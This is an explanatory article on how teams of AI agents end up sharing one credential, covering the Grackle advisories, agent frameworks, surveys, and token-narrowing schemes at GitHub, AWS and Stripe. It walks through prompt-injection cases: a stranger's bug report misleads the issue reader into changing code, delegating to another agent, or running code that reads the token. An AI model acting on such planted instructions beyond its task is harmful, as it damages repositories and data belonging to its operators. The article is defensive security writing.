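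OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw*, a machine-generated summary of the same advisory, lists five tools that lacked the check. These tools update, delete or resume tasks, and end or resume sessions. The summary also reports that an agent whose token had no workspace could read the tasks in every workspace. Grackle had a function for revoking an agent's token early, but only its tests called that function, so a stolen token worked until it expired.

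The default settings probably limited who could exploit the five tools. According to the documentation for version 0.117.0, an affected version, an agent's token does not permit any of them by default, so an attacker would presumably have needed an agent with wider permissions, such as an orchestrator. But the default set includes the tools for listing and viewing tasks, so the flaw that exposed other workspaces' tasks may have been easier to exploit.

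Grackle is also a small project, with 19 stars on GitHub in June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Its flaws show how this design can fail, but they aren't evidence of how often it does.

The same design had already failed once that year. GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026), from March, describes two Grackle knowledge-search tools that did not check the caller's workspace. An agent could read another workspace's notes by putting that workspace's identifier in its request. Because every tool used the same full key, the developers had to remember to add the check to each new tool.

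OffSeq reports that the July advisory recommends checking every caller's permissions at a single point in the tool server. That would make it harder to forget a check, but the tool server would still call the main server with the full key. As of July 12, GitLab's database listed no fixed version.

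## How a team of agents comes to share one account

Agents running in a single process can share an account without a tool server. If the developer wrote the release team as one Python program, all four agents would be objects in its memory and could use the same authenticated connection to GitHub.

### One client behind every tool

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are software libraries for building teams of agents. LangGraph, made by LangChain, treats each agent as a step in a graph. CrewAI gives agents roles and tasks, and AutoGen has them converse. (Microsoft, which created AutoGen, now directs new projects to a successor called Agent Framework.) In all three, a basic agent combines a model, some instructions and a list of tools, and a tool can be an ordinary function. Leaving aside the differences between the libraries, the code for two of the release agents might look like this:

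```python
github = GitHubClient(token=environment["GITHUB_TOKEN"])

def read_issue(repo, number):
    return github.get_issue(repo, number)

def open_pull_request(repo, branch, title):
    return github.create_pull_request(repo, branch, title)

issue_reader = Agent(tools=[read_issue])
code_writer  = Agent(tools=[read_issue, open_pull_request])
```

The first line runs once, when the program starts. It reads the token from the environment and creates a client, an object that sends requests to GitHub and attaches the token to each one. Both functions use that client, but neither takes it as an argument. As with a tool server, the model receives a description of each function and its arguments but never the token. When the model outputs a call to `read_issue`, the framework runs the function, which sends the request through the client.

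The sharing happens in the last two lines. `read_issue` appears in both lists, but the program contains only one such function, which uses one client. The developer gave the code writer access to the account just by typing the function's name a second time.

The two agents would still share a token if the developer removed `read_issue` from the code writer's list, because `open_pull_request` uses the same client. To separate them, the developer would have to create a second token, build a second client with it, and write the issue reader's function to use that client. The libraries allow this, but the shortest program that works has one client.

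LangChain's ready-made GitHub tools follow the same pattern. The developer creates one authenticated wrapper around GitHub's API, and the toolkit uses it for all its tools, from the one that reads an issue to the one that deletes a file. The developer can then divide the tools among several agents, which will all act through the same GitHub account.

### What a tool list removes and what it leaves

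A tool list does limit an agent. If a stranger's bug report tells the issue reader to change some code, and the issue reader has no function for changing code, the attempt fails. The developer gets this protection with little effort and without changing anything at GitHub.

Suppose the developer's token covers 40 repositories and permits five kinds of action in each: reading issues, commenting on issues, reading code, changing code and opening pull requests. (A real token with the `repo` scope permits more.) The token then allows 40 × 5 = 200 combinations of repository and action. The issue reader needs only one of them, reading issues in the repository that the team is about to release.

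Giving the issue reader only `read_issue` removes four of the five kinds of action, which eliminates 160 of the 200 combinations of action and repository. The other 40 remain because the function takes the repository as an argument, and the model can name any repository the token covers. The 39 repositories the agent doesn't need include private projects, whose issues may describe unfixed security flaws.

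The developer can remove those too by writing the repository's name into the function, so that the model supplies only the issue number. LangChain's GitHub wrapper similarly takes the repository from the developer's settings. With the repository fixed, the issue reader is limited to the one combination it needs, but the token still permits all 200.

| What the issue reader has | Combinations it can use | Combinations the token permits |
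|---|---|---|
| Functions for all five actions, in any repository | 200 | 200 |
| `read_issue`, with the repository as an argument | 40 | 200 |
| `read_issue`, fixed to one repository | 1 | 200 |
| `read_issue`, fixed to one repository, and a shell that has the token | 200 | 200 |
| `read_issue` and a separate token for reading issues in one repository | 1 | 1 |

The issue reader has the same access in the third and last rows, but GitHub enforces the limit in the last row and only the developer's program enforces it in the third. GitHub will refuse any other request made with that token, whatever happens inside the program. The program's limit holds only while every request goes through that one function and the function is correct.

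Several ordinary changes would let an agent get around its list of tools. A developer might add a general-purpose tool, such as one that sends any request to GitHub's API, because writing a function for each action is tedious. A function that builds a web address from the model's arguments without checking them might let a crafted argument reach other data. A tool that runs code is the most direct way around the list. AutoGen, for example, can run model-written code on the developer's machine or in a Docker container, and recommends the container. On the developer's machine, such code could read the token from the environment, as the code writer's shell commands can.

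An agent can also ask another agent to do something it cannot do itself. CrewAI's optional `allow_delegation` setting gives an agent tools for passing work or questions to other agents. If the issue reader had this setting, a malicious bug report could lead it to ask the code writer, which has the necessary function, to change the code. Even without the setting, the issue reader's summary goes to the orchestrator, which might include the stranger's instruction in the next task.

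Separate tokens would not stop this last attack. The code writer needs permission to change code in the repository, so GitHub would accept the change even under the code writer's own narrow token. The narrow token would, however, limit the damage to that one repository, while the shared token exposes 40.

### One service account across separate services

Larger companies often run each agent as a separate service, perhaps on a different machine and maintained by a different team. These agents don't share memory, so they can't share a client object, but they can still share an account if each service loads the same key when it starts.

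Suppose the company runs the four release agents this way and creates a GitHub service account for them called `release-bot`. The account can change code because the code writer needs to. The issue reader, misled by a bug report, then changes a file. GitHub accepts the request, which is identical to one the code writer might have sent, and its log records only that `release-bot` changed the file.

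To find out which agent made a request, the company has to search its own records for an agent that made such a request at that time. That works if every agent logs its calls reliably, but an agent that someone has taken over may not. The company also can't block only the issue reader at GitHub, because revoking the key stops all four agents. It would have to stop the issue reader's service and hope that nobody had copied the key.

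Giving each agent its own account would solve these problems, but it would not show who an agent was acting for. Suppose 30 developers can send requests to the release team through Slack, and one who has no access to the company's payroll repository asks for a summary of its issues. If the issue reader's account can read them, GitHub will return them, and the issue reader becomes a confused deputy. In a paper on securing agents in companies, OpenAI lists verifying who an agent is acting for as one of the tasks of security teams. With a service account, as with a remote tool server that uses its own token, the company's own software has to make that check.

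The same thing can happen inside one program. The `github` client in the pseudocode exists before any user makes a request, so every user's request goes through it. LangChain lets a developer give a tool information about the current run, such as the user's identity, without showing it to the model. The tool could use this to choose a client that holds that user's own token. GitHub would then apply the right user's permissions, but its log would show the user's name for everything the agent did, and the agent would have all of the user's access, whatever the task.

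### How many organizations share credentials among agents

At least six surveys from 2026 address how common these arrangements are. Companies that sell products for managing agents or software access paid for five of them, and each company has a commercial interest in finding that customers manage agents badly.

Gravitee, which sells a gateway for governing agents, surveyed 919 executives and practitioners, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry association, ran two surveys for vendors of identity software. Strata commissioned the first, published in February as *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) discloses that Aembit financed the second and helped write its questionnaire.

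Postman, which makes tools for developing APIs, ran the largest survey, with nearly 9,000 respondents. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*. Postman also sells Passport, a credential product that Chehab (2026) presents in *Enterprises* as a cure for the uncontrolled spread of keys. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran the fifth survey for Cequence, a security vendor, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the results. The technology news site VentureBeat published the sixth as *The agent security gap*.

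| Survey | Respondents | Answer closest to sharing an account | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 919 | Uses shared API keys for agent-to-agent authentication | 45.6% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | 285 or more | Authenticates agents through shared service accounts | 35% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit (Baron) | 228 | Agents typically act under a shared or generic service account | 43% |
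| Postman (Pogorelec) | Nearly 9,000 | Lets agents use the same credentials as any other API client | About 30% |
| EMA for Cequence (SecureWorld) | 202 | Agents share or inherit credentials from human or service accounts | 3% |
| VentureBeat | 107 | Some or most agents share credentials | 69% |

Much of the difference between the figures, which run from 3 to 69 percent, comes from what each survey counted. VentureBeat counted any sharing among agents, so its 69 percent combines organizations that said many agents still shared credentials with those that said agents mostly ran on shared keys or borrowed accounts. EMA asked about policy. In its survey, 54.5 percent of organizations required a unique identity for each agent and enforced the rule, and another 32.2 percent had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. Some of that second group's agents presumably share credentials. Adding the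 whole group to the 3 percent that admitted sharing would give about 35 percent, close to Strata's and Postman's results.

In the survey for Aembit, respondents could choose several answers to the question of how an agent's identity is "typically represented" when it performs an action. An application or workload identity (one that belongs to a piece of software) was chosen by 52 percent, a dedicated identity for the agent by 36 percent, and a human user's identity by 31 percent. The 43 percent who chose shared accounts therefore have some agents that use them. The Cloud Security Alliance asked how an agent's access is typically determined, and those answers added up to roughly 100 percent. Only 11 percent chose a shared or generic account, while 23 percent said that access followed the permissions of the person making the request. The data don't support the heading over the first result,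 that most agents borrow an identity, because the survey counted organizations, not agents.

Gravitee's 45.6 percent figure is the one people are most likely to misread. According to Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), it concerns "agent-to-agent authentication", which is how one agent proves to another that it may make a request. A company could use one shared key for that and still give each agent its own GitHub account. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, shortens the phrase to "agent authentication", which sounds much broader. Gravitee also found that 25.5 percent of deployed agents could create other agents and assign them tasks, which Claw Times reports as a quarter of enterprises. Gravitee's more useful result here is that only 21.9 percent of respondents treated agents as independent identities with their own credentials and permissions.

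Two other answers are ambiguous. Strata reports that 44 percent of organizations use static API keys for agents, but the Cloud Security Alliance's press release says they "use or plan to use" them. If the same wording applied to shared service accounts, the 35 percent would include some organizations that had not yet set any up. A static key also isn't necessarily shared, since a company can issue one to each agent. Postman's phrase "the same credentials as any other API client" could describe an agent that shares another program's key or one that has an ordinary key of its own.

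Only a quarter of the organizations in Postman's survey had agents calling their APIs in production, and about four in ten respondents had not worked out how agents' credentials and identity should work. Sharing was more common among companies that design their APIs before the software around them (43.2 percent) than among those that never do (23.0 percent). Pogorelec notes that the first group runs many more agents and did better at almost everything else, including giving agents their own identities. Companies seem to give some agents separate identities while continuing to add others that share.

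VentureBeat's survey is the only one of the six without a vendor behind it, but it is also the smallest. Its respondents chose to take part, and all worked at organizations with more than 100 employees. VentureBeat reports that 32 percent, or about 34 organizations, gave every agent its own scoped identity, but its comparison of security incidents includes only 22 organizations in that group. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so about a dozen apparently said both that every agent had its own identity and that some agents shared one. The share with no sharing may therefore be nearer to 21 percent, which is close to Gravitee's figure.

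The incident data are at best suggestive of a link to credential sharing. Of the 74 organizations with shared credentials, 47 had had an incident or a near miss in the past year, against 9 of the 22 without. VentureBeat says the gap "suggests significance". By a standard chi-squared test, though, a difference at least this large would appear about 6 percent of the time even if sharing made no difference, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. Organizations that share credentials may also differ in other ways, such as how many agents they run. A later report, VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, found credential sharing in nearly two-thirds of agent fleets, but with samples of this size the small drop from 69 percent is weak evidence of a trend.

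All six surveys probably miss much of the sharing inside single programs. A security manager may know how many service accounts the company has, but would have to read the code to learn that two agents in a Python program use the same client. Someone who issued one account to the release program could honestly answer that the agent has its own identity, unaware that the program contains four agents.

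The surveys are more informative about whether organizations can tell who did what. In Baron's report, only 32 percent of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary drops "very" and says the other 68 percent cannot clearly distinguish them, which overstates the result. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever initiated it. Many companies may therefore be able to reconstruct what happened from their own records, even when the account name doesn't show who acted.

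Separate identities do not guarantee narrow permissions either. In EMA's survey, 54.5 percent of organizations enforced unique identities, but only 32.7 percent said they limited each agent's access to its task. Another 38.1 percent gave agents broad standing access with periodic reviews, and nearly 11 percent gave them all the permissions of whoever deployed them. An issue reader with its own account and all 200 combinations would be easy to identify in GitHub's log, but it could still change the code in 40 repositories.

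## Why most API credentials cannot be narrowed by their holder

To confine the issue reader to issues in one repository, someone has to create a token that permits only that. A program that holds a broad API key usually cannot make a narrower one from it, so the orchestrator often cannot create this token, even though it knows each subagent's task and already holds a token with more than enough authority.

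### How a service checks a key

An ordinary API key is a long random string. The service that issues the key stores it, or a hash of it, in a database along with the account it belongs to and the actions it permits. When a request arrives, the service looks up the key and applies the permissions it finds.

The service stores a key's permissions in its database, not in the key itself, so the orchestrator can't narrow them by editing the key. If it changes even one character, the key will no longer match any database entry and the service will reject it. A key limited to reading issues needs its own entry, which only the issuer can add.

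Some services use tokens that contain their own permissions. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a list of statements, called claims, with a signature that the issuer computes using a secret key. A service can check the signature without looking anything up. The holder can often read the claims but cannot change them, because any edit makes the signature invalid. An orchestrator therefore cannot remove a permission from the token, just as a thief cannot add one.

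On April 27, 2026, GitHub began moving the tokens of GitHub Apps, its accounts for software, to a format that contains a JWT. GitHub made the change for speed and reliability, and the new format gives holders no way to narrow their tokens.

### What an orchestrator would need

Suppose the orchestrator starts an issue-reading subagent to summarize issue 12. By then the task is defined: the subagent needs only read access to one known repository, and the job should take a few minutes. A developer who creates the token a month earlier doesn't know these details and has to allow for every task the agent might get. Surapani and colleagues draw a similar contrast between checking each action when it happens and relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

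In pseudocode, the orchestrator would need something like this:

```python
narrow_token = issuer.narrow(
    token=my_token,
    repository="release-repo",
    permissions={"issues": "read"},
    minutes=15,
)
issue_reader = start_agent(token=narrow_token)
```

For this to work, the issuer must offer such a call to programs, not just a web page for people. The orchestrator's own credential must be enough to authorize the call, and GitHub must accept the token it returns. The issue reader must also be unable to trade its token for a broader one or read the orchestrator's token from a neighboring process.

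An issuer may have good reason not to let a program use its token to create narrower ones. A thief who stole the orchestrator's token could also use it to create tokens, and would keep access if those still worked after the developer revoked the stolen one. An issuer can limit this danger by making the new tokens short-lived or by revoking them along with the original, but requiring a person to log in to create a token is simpler.

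### GitHub's web form and its call for apps

The developer creates a personal access token by filling in a form on GitHub's website. For a fine-grained token, the developer chooses repositories, permissions and an expiry date, though every such token can also read all public repositories. Other software can create a link that fills in part of the form, including the permissions and a lifetime of 1 to 366 days or no expiry. An orchestrator could create a link that requests read access to issues for one day, but the link cannot select the repository. A person would still have to open the link, choose the repository, click "Generate token", and copy the token back to the program.

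This is manageable for four agents with fixed jobs, but not for subagents that an orchestrator starts as it works. A user can create at most 50 fine-grained tokens. At Claude Code's default of 20 subagents at once, a developer who made a token for each one would reach the limit in the third batch unless someone deleted old tokens. Some organizations also require an administrator to approve each token, and until it is approved, the token can read only public resources.

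GitHub once offered an API that let programs create personal access tokens. In a notice to companies that run its software on their own machines, GitHub set the API's removal for November 13, 2020, and told developers to use the web flow instead. The lack of such an API is therefore GitHub's choice about who may create tokens, not a technical limit.

For automation, GitHub recommends a GitHub App. An organization installs the app and decides which repositories and permissions it gets. A program that holds the app's private key can then obtain an "installation token" for some or all of that access. The program signs a JWT with the private key and sends it in a POST request to `/app/installations/INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens`. For the issue reader, the body of the request would be:

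```json
{
  "repositories": ["release-repo"],
  "permissions": {"issues": "read"}
}
```

GitHub returns a token that expires after one hour. The request can name up to 500 repositories, and GitHub will not include any repository or permission the organization did not grant to the app. GitHub's reference for the call lists dozens of permissions, most with a choice between read and write.

This is close to what the orchestrator needs, but if the program leaves out both fields, the token covers every repository and permission the app has.

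The holder of an installation token cannot use it to make this request. To hand part of its job to a helper, the issue reader would have to pass on its own token or ask the program that holds the private key to make the request. That program can obtain the app's full access at any time, so an orchestrator that has been given the key holds something more powerful than any token it hands out.

GitHub has a similar call, "Create a scoped access token", for tokens that act on behalf of a user who has authorized an app. It takes the user's broad token and returns one limited to chosen repositories and permissions. But the caller must also supply the app's client secret, so a subagent that holds only the user's token cannot make the call.

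### AWS session policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, comes closer to letting a credential's holder narrow it. According to AWS's *GetFederationToken*, a program that holds an ordinary user account's long-term access key can use that key alone to request temporary credentials with fewer permissions.

The program sends a session policy, a short document that lists actions and the resources they apply to. The new credentials permit only what appears both in that document and in the user's own permissions:

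*session permissions = user's permissions ∩ session policy*

Suppose a user can read and write files in 12 storage folders, and the orchestrator sends a policy that permits reading and deleting in one of them. The subagent can only read files in that folder, because the policy doesn't permit writing and the user has no permission to delete.

The credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. If the program sends no policy, they carry no permissions, which is a safer default than GitHub's. As an exception to the formula, the owner of a resource can grant access to the new session by name, in addition to what the policy permits.

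The subagent cannot repeat the process, because AWS does not let these temporary credentials request others. An orchestrator that expects several layers of subagents would need a different operation, described in AWS's *AssumeRole*. A role is a set of permissions that users and programs approved by an administrator can take on for a limited time. The caller can attach a session policy, and AWS again grants only the permissions that both the policy and the role allow. A session lasts from 15 minutes to as long as 12 hours, depending on the role.

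Programs that already hold temporary AWS credentials can use them to assume another role for up to one hour. This allows a chain of delegation, but access does not necessarily shrink at each step, because AWS intersects the new session policy with the permissions of the new role, not with those of the caller. If an administrator lets a narrow role assume a broad one, the subagent can end up with more access than its parent. If the caller omits the session policy, the session gets everything the role permits.

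The session policy is also limited to 2,048 characters. The full name of an AWS resource can easily take 50, so a policy has room for about 40 names at most, and in practice fewer.

Nobody could tell from the shared `release-bot` account's log which agent had acted. `AssumeRole` would help, because the caller has to name each session and AWS's logs can show the name. An orchestrator could call one session `issue-reader-12`, for example. Stopping that agent is harder, because temporary credentials remain valid until they expire. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* adds that AWS evaluates permissions each time the credentials are used, so an administrator can still cut off access by changing the permissions.

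### Stripe's restricted keys

The payments company Stripe gives every new account a secret key. According to Stripe, a person, agent or system with this key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts.

A developer can use a restricted key instead of Stripe's secret key and set each resource to "None", "Read" or "Write". According to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, every request in the API falls under at least one of these permissions. A restricted key can therefore replace the secret key for any job. Stripe also lets developers tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent.

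The scope can be quite narrow, but a person has to choose it in the Dashboard, Stripe's web interface. API Evangelist (2026), a site about the API industry, looked for a way to automate this and found no public API call that lets users create their own keys. Its script for setting up Stripe therefore starts with a person pasting a key into an environment variable.

Stripe is testing one exception, which lets developers who publish a Stripe App, an add-on that other Stripe customers install, apply for permission to create and manage keys for those customers. Stripe has to review the app first, which can take several days, and each customer has to authorize it. API Evangelist reports that such apps will not be able to create unrestricted keys once the feature leaves preview. An ordinary program that runs a few agents for one company would gain little from the feature.

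Suppose a shop's support team has an orchestrator with a restricted Stripe key that can read charges and issue refunds. The orchestrator starts a subagent to look up one charge. Stripe has a read-only permission for charges, but the orchestrator cannot get a key with only that permission, so it passes on its own key, which can also issue refunds.

Some services may offer only an account-wide key, in which case even the developer cannot get a narrower one. Grackle's main server seems to have worked this way, since Grackle's tool server called it with one full key on behalf of every agent.

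| Credential | Who can obtain a narrower one | How finely | By what means | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic token | The user, logged in | Broad scopes, in every repository the user can reach | Web form | Until a chosen date, or no expiry |
| GitHub fine-grained token | The user, sometimes with an administrator's approval | Chosen repositories, with separate permissions | Web form | Until a chosen date, or no expiry |
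| GitHub App installation token | A program with the app's private key | Up to 500 named repositories, with separate permissions | `POST` to `access_tokens` | 1 hour |
| AWS long-term user key | A program with that key | Single actions and resources | `GetFederationToken` | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
| AWS role | A user or program that the role trusts | Single actions and resources | `AssumeRole` | 15 minutes to 12 hours, or 1 hour in a chain |
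| Stripe secret or restricted key | A person with access to the Dashboard | None, Read or Write for each resource | Web form | Until someone expires it |

### Whether the missing piece is the token

The comparison only partly supports the common explanation that credentials are shared because suitable tokens do not exist. An orchestrator that has a GitHub personal access token or a Stripe key cannot get a narrower credential without a person's help. But AWS has calls designed to issue narrower credentials, and a company can get narrower GitHub tokens if it is willing to set up a GitHub App.

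The lack of an API call for narrowing a token also doesn't explain why agents with fixed jobs share one. The developer of the release team could fill in GitHub's form twice, once for the issue reader and once for the code writer, and give each agent its own token. The lack of a call matters much more when an orchestrator decides at run time how many subagents to start and what they should do.

Agent frameworks generally do not use the calls that exist for narrowing credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three agent libraries, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of them narrows a subagent's authority by default. One probable reason is that every service handles narrowing differently. To offer `start_agent(permissions=...)`, a framework would have to sign a JWT and use GitHub's permission names for one service and write a policy in Amazon's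 format for another, and it would have no way to narrow a Stripe credential.

Short-lived tokens also fit badly with the way developers configure tool servers. If a server reads its token from the `env` block at start-up and the developer puts an installation token there, the server will stop working after an hour unless something fetches a new token and passes it to the server. GitHub's libraries can renew installation tokens automatically, but they need to authenticate as the app, which puts the more powerful credential back in the server's process.

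GitHub, AWS and Stripe are large companies with elaborate permission systems, so credentials are probably harder to narrow at smaller services than these examples suggest. They still show that the obstacle is often the interface rather than the token. GitHub can already issue a one-hour token that only reads issues in one repository, but it does not let the holder of a personal access token request one.

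### OAuth Token Exchange

A shared standard could spare frameworks from writing different code for each service. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines such a standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which lets a program give an authorization server one token and receive another.

Suppose a company hosts its code on its own service, `code-host`, and runs an authorization server that the service trusts. The orchestrator holds a token for the developer and wants one for the issue reader. With the names of the token types left out, its request would contain:

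```text
grant_type     = token-exchange
subject_token  = <the developer's token>
actor_token    = <the issue reader's token>
audience       = code-host
scope          = issues:read
```

The exchange then goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator sends the request to the authorization server, normally along with proof of its own identity.
2. The server checks both tokens. The subject token identifies the developer, on whose behalf the work happens, and the actor token identifies the issue reader, which will do it.
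3. The server applies its own rules to decide whether the issue reader may act for the developer at `code-host`, and with what scope.
4. If it agrees, it returns a new token, usually with a lifetime. It must also report the scope if this differs from what the orchestrator asked for.
5. The orchestrator gives the new token to the issue reader, which presents it to `code-host`.

If the new token is a JWT, its claims might look like this:

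```json
{
  "sub": "developer",
  "act": {"sub": "issue-reader"},
  "aud": "code-host",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796472900
}
```

The `act` claim identifies the acting agent, so `code-host` can record both the developer and the issue reader. If the issue reader later exchanged this token for a helper's token, the server could put the helper in `act` and nest the issue reader inside it. The nested names are only a history. Under the standard, a service must not consider earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request.

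A subject token can also carry a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for the token's subject. The authorization server could use this claim to refuse an exchange for an agent the developer never approved. If the orchestrator leaves out the actor token, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the developer, which the standard calls impersonation.

In the standard's main example, a web server receives a user's token and must call a second server behind it. It exchanges the token for one that works only at the second server and expires after 60 seconds. A remote MCP server is in the same position and must not forward its caller's token.

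Token exchange does not necessarily narrow a token's permissions. The `scope` field is optional, and Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide what a new token permits. In another of their examples, a token with the scopes `orders`, `profile` and `history` is exchanged for one with the same scopes that expires about 50 minutes later than the original. They recommend limiting scope and lifetime to reduce the potential for abuse, but the protocol doesn't require either.

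A careless request can also produce more access than the orchestrator intended. If the orchestrator requests two scopes at two services in a single token request, it is requesting both scopes at both services. An agent that needed only to read at one and write at the other would be able to read and write at both. The orchestrator would do better to request a separate token for each service.

Token exchange works only if the authorization server supports it, recognizes the company's agents, and applies sensible rules, and if the service accepts the tokens that server issues. The release team's developer cannot arrange this alone. Even if the company set up a working exchange server, GitHub would reject the server's tokens unless it had agreed to accept them.

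After the exchange, the new token is also largely independent of the old one. Revoking the developer's token does not necessarily revoke the issue reader's, because the standard leaves that to each implementation.

Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce, among others, were already using the pattern in production when the standard came out, according to a self-issued.info post by someone who helped write the standard. Their use shows that the pattern works for large organizations, but an agent may not be able to use it with the services a developer needs.

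### Macaroons and Biscuit

Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let the holder narrow a token offline, without asking the issuer. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the rule they share: any holder can add restrictions, and none can remove them. A macaroon does this with a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short tag and cannot practically be run backwards. The service computes a first tag from a secret key, *K*, and each added restriction produces a new tag from the previous one:

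*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token ID)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "only read issues")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "only before 15:00")

The orchestrator receives *t*₀, adds the two restrictions itself, and gives the issue reader the token ID, the restrictions and *t*₂. The issue reader could add a third restriction for a helper, but it could not remove the second, because that would require *t*₁, which it cannot work out from *t*₂. The service knows *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the final tag matches. Biscuit gets a similar result with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding a secret that could create new ones.

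This is almost exactly the `narrow` function in the pseudocode above, but it helps only if the service accepts such tokens and can interpret their restrictions. A developer cannot turn a GitHub personal access token into a macaroon, because GitHub would look up the whole string and find no matching token. Either every service would have to adopt the format, or the developer would have to put a program in front of the service that checks macaroons and holds the ordinary token without revealing it to callers.

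### How the standards compare

Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for delegating authority safely among agents and judge how far nine existing standards and token formats can meet each one. Besides those already described, the nine include OpenID Connect (OIDC), which adds user login to OAuth, and SPIFFE/SPIRE, which gives running programs short-lived cryptographic identities. Mutual TLS (mTLS) and DPoP tie a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief cannot use the token without the key.

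| Requirement | Met directly by | Met partly by |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Authority traceable to a person at every step | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OIDC, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE/SPIRE, MCP |
| R2. Delegation can only narrow scope | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange |
| R3. Token works only for its intended holder | SPIFFE/SPIRE, mTLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| R4. Short-lived credentials | OIDC, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE/SPIRE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
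| R5. Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE/SPIRE | None |
| R6. Revocation that takes effect promptly | None | OIDC, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE/SPIRE, macaroons, Biscuit |
| R7. Complete, tamper-evident records | None | OIDC, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| R8. Access decisions made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

GitHub's, AWS's and Stripe's ordinary credentials do not use either of the two formats that guarantee narrowing. No standard specifies how to issue, at each handoff, a token that is narrower than the last, tied to the subagent, short-lived, and checked outside the model. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the parts of such a scheme exist but that no standard combines them.

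The two researchers based the table on their reading of the specifications. They did not test the standards for it, and they invite readers to question individual entries. Some look doubtful. A macaroon shows which restrictions a token has but not who added them, so its top rating for traceability may be too high. Another table in the paper rates MCP differently on replacing keys, revocation and record keeping. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access, and they built their own program to fill the gap they describe.

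Their main conclusion does have some independent support. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed an overlapping group of standards four months earlier and also found that none covered everything agents need. They judged that OAuth 2.0 handles a single handoff well but not a chain of them. That seems to conflict with the full marks for Token Exchange on traceability, since nested `act` claims can record a chain of any length. The difference is probably one of emphasis, because Token Exchange can record who passed authority to whom but doesn't narrow that authority along the way.

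The table covers only published standards and leaves out the services' own interfaces, so it understates what developers can do now. For example, a program with an AWS key can use AWS's session policies, which are not an industry standard, to give a subagent 15 minutes of read access to one folder.

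## Why developers choose the broad key

The developer could use GitHub's web form to make a narrower token for the issue reader in a few minutes, so the limits of token formats do not force the release team's agents to share one GitHub token. But the developer would have to do the same for other agents, and again whenever a token expired.

### Two tokens or eight

The release team has four agents and uses two services. If every agent had its own token for each service, the developer would manage 8 tokens instead of 2. Replacing each token every 90 days, the developer would make about 32 replacements a year instead of 8.

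To replace a token, the developer fills in the form, copies the new token to wherever the tool server reads it, restarts the server, and deletes the old one. According to GitHub, some host applications, such as Windsurf, accept only a token written directly into the configuration file, so the developer also has to edit that file every time.

These numbers overstate the work that least privilege adds, because most of the agents don't need most of the tokens. The issue reader and the code writer each need one for GitHub, and the release poster needs one for Slack. That makes 3 tokens and 12 replacements a year, only 4 more replacements than with the shared pair. At ten minutes each, those 4 take 40 minutes a year. But ten agents that each used the same three services would need 30 tokens and 120 replacements a year, compared with 3 and 12 if they shared tokens.

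Setup is probably a bigger obstacle than renewal. GitHub's local server reads one token at start-up, so a developer who wants to give two agents separate tokens has to run two copies and make sure each agent can use only its own. A GitHub App, which GitHub recommends for long-lived integrations, avoids manual renewals, but the developer first has to register the app, have the organization install it, and store its private key safely. Someone trying out an agent for an afternoon has little reason to do all that, and the trial version may stay in use for years.

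The developer can avoid renewals by choosing a token with no expiry date. GitHub strongly recommends setting an expiry date, and it automatically removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year. But a busy team uses its shared token too often for GitHub to remove it under that rule.

Two people quoted by the security company ReversingLabs also blame haste and habit. Tomer Yahalom of Astrix Security says that developers rush to use MCP, and that people often think secure authentication is slower and more complicated. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions says that many organizations treat tool servers as internal developer infrastructure rather than production systems, and so don't enforce narrow scopes or regular replacement of credentials. These are impressions, and Astrix sells a product for managing agents' credentials. But they are consistent with the extra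 work involved, which is small for a system that someone maintains but hard to justify for an experiment.

### Narrow tokens fail and broad ones seem to work

Suppose the developer gives the issue reader a token for one repository, and the next release includes a second repository. The issue reader's request fails, the release stalls, and the developer widens the token that day. With the broad `repo` scope, the request would have succeeded. GitHub returns no error when a token permits 200 combinations of repository and action but its holder uses only one. Errors therefore regularly prompt developers to add permissions, but almost nothing prompts them to remove any.

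Some tool authors advertise that their tools avoid such errors. Glama's directory page for *personal-github-mcp*, a small tool server, reproduces the server author's promise of "no 403s from a shared connector's scopes". (A service returns error 403 when it refuses a request.) The server gives Claude a single tool that can send any request to GitHub's API, including deletions. Its author still recommends a fine-grained token, so a user could use the tool with a narrow credential, but every permission the user left out could bring back the 403 errors.

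A token that is too narrow can fail without a clear error. GitHub's own server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, so an agent may lack the tool it needs. The developer will still notice that the work isn't done, but may take longer to find out why. A broader token fixes the problem without diagnosis, which makes it more tempting when the cause is obscure.

### How Codex came to pass on everything

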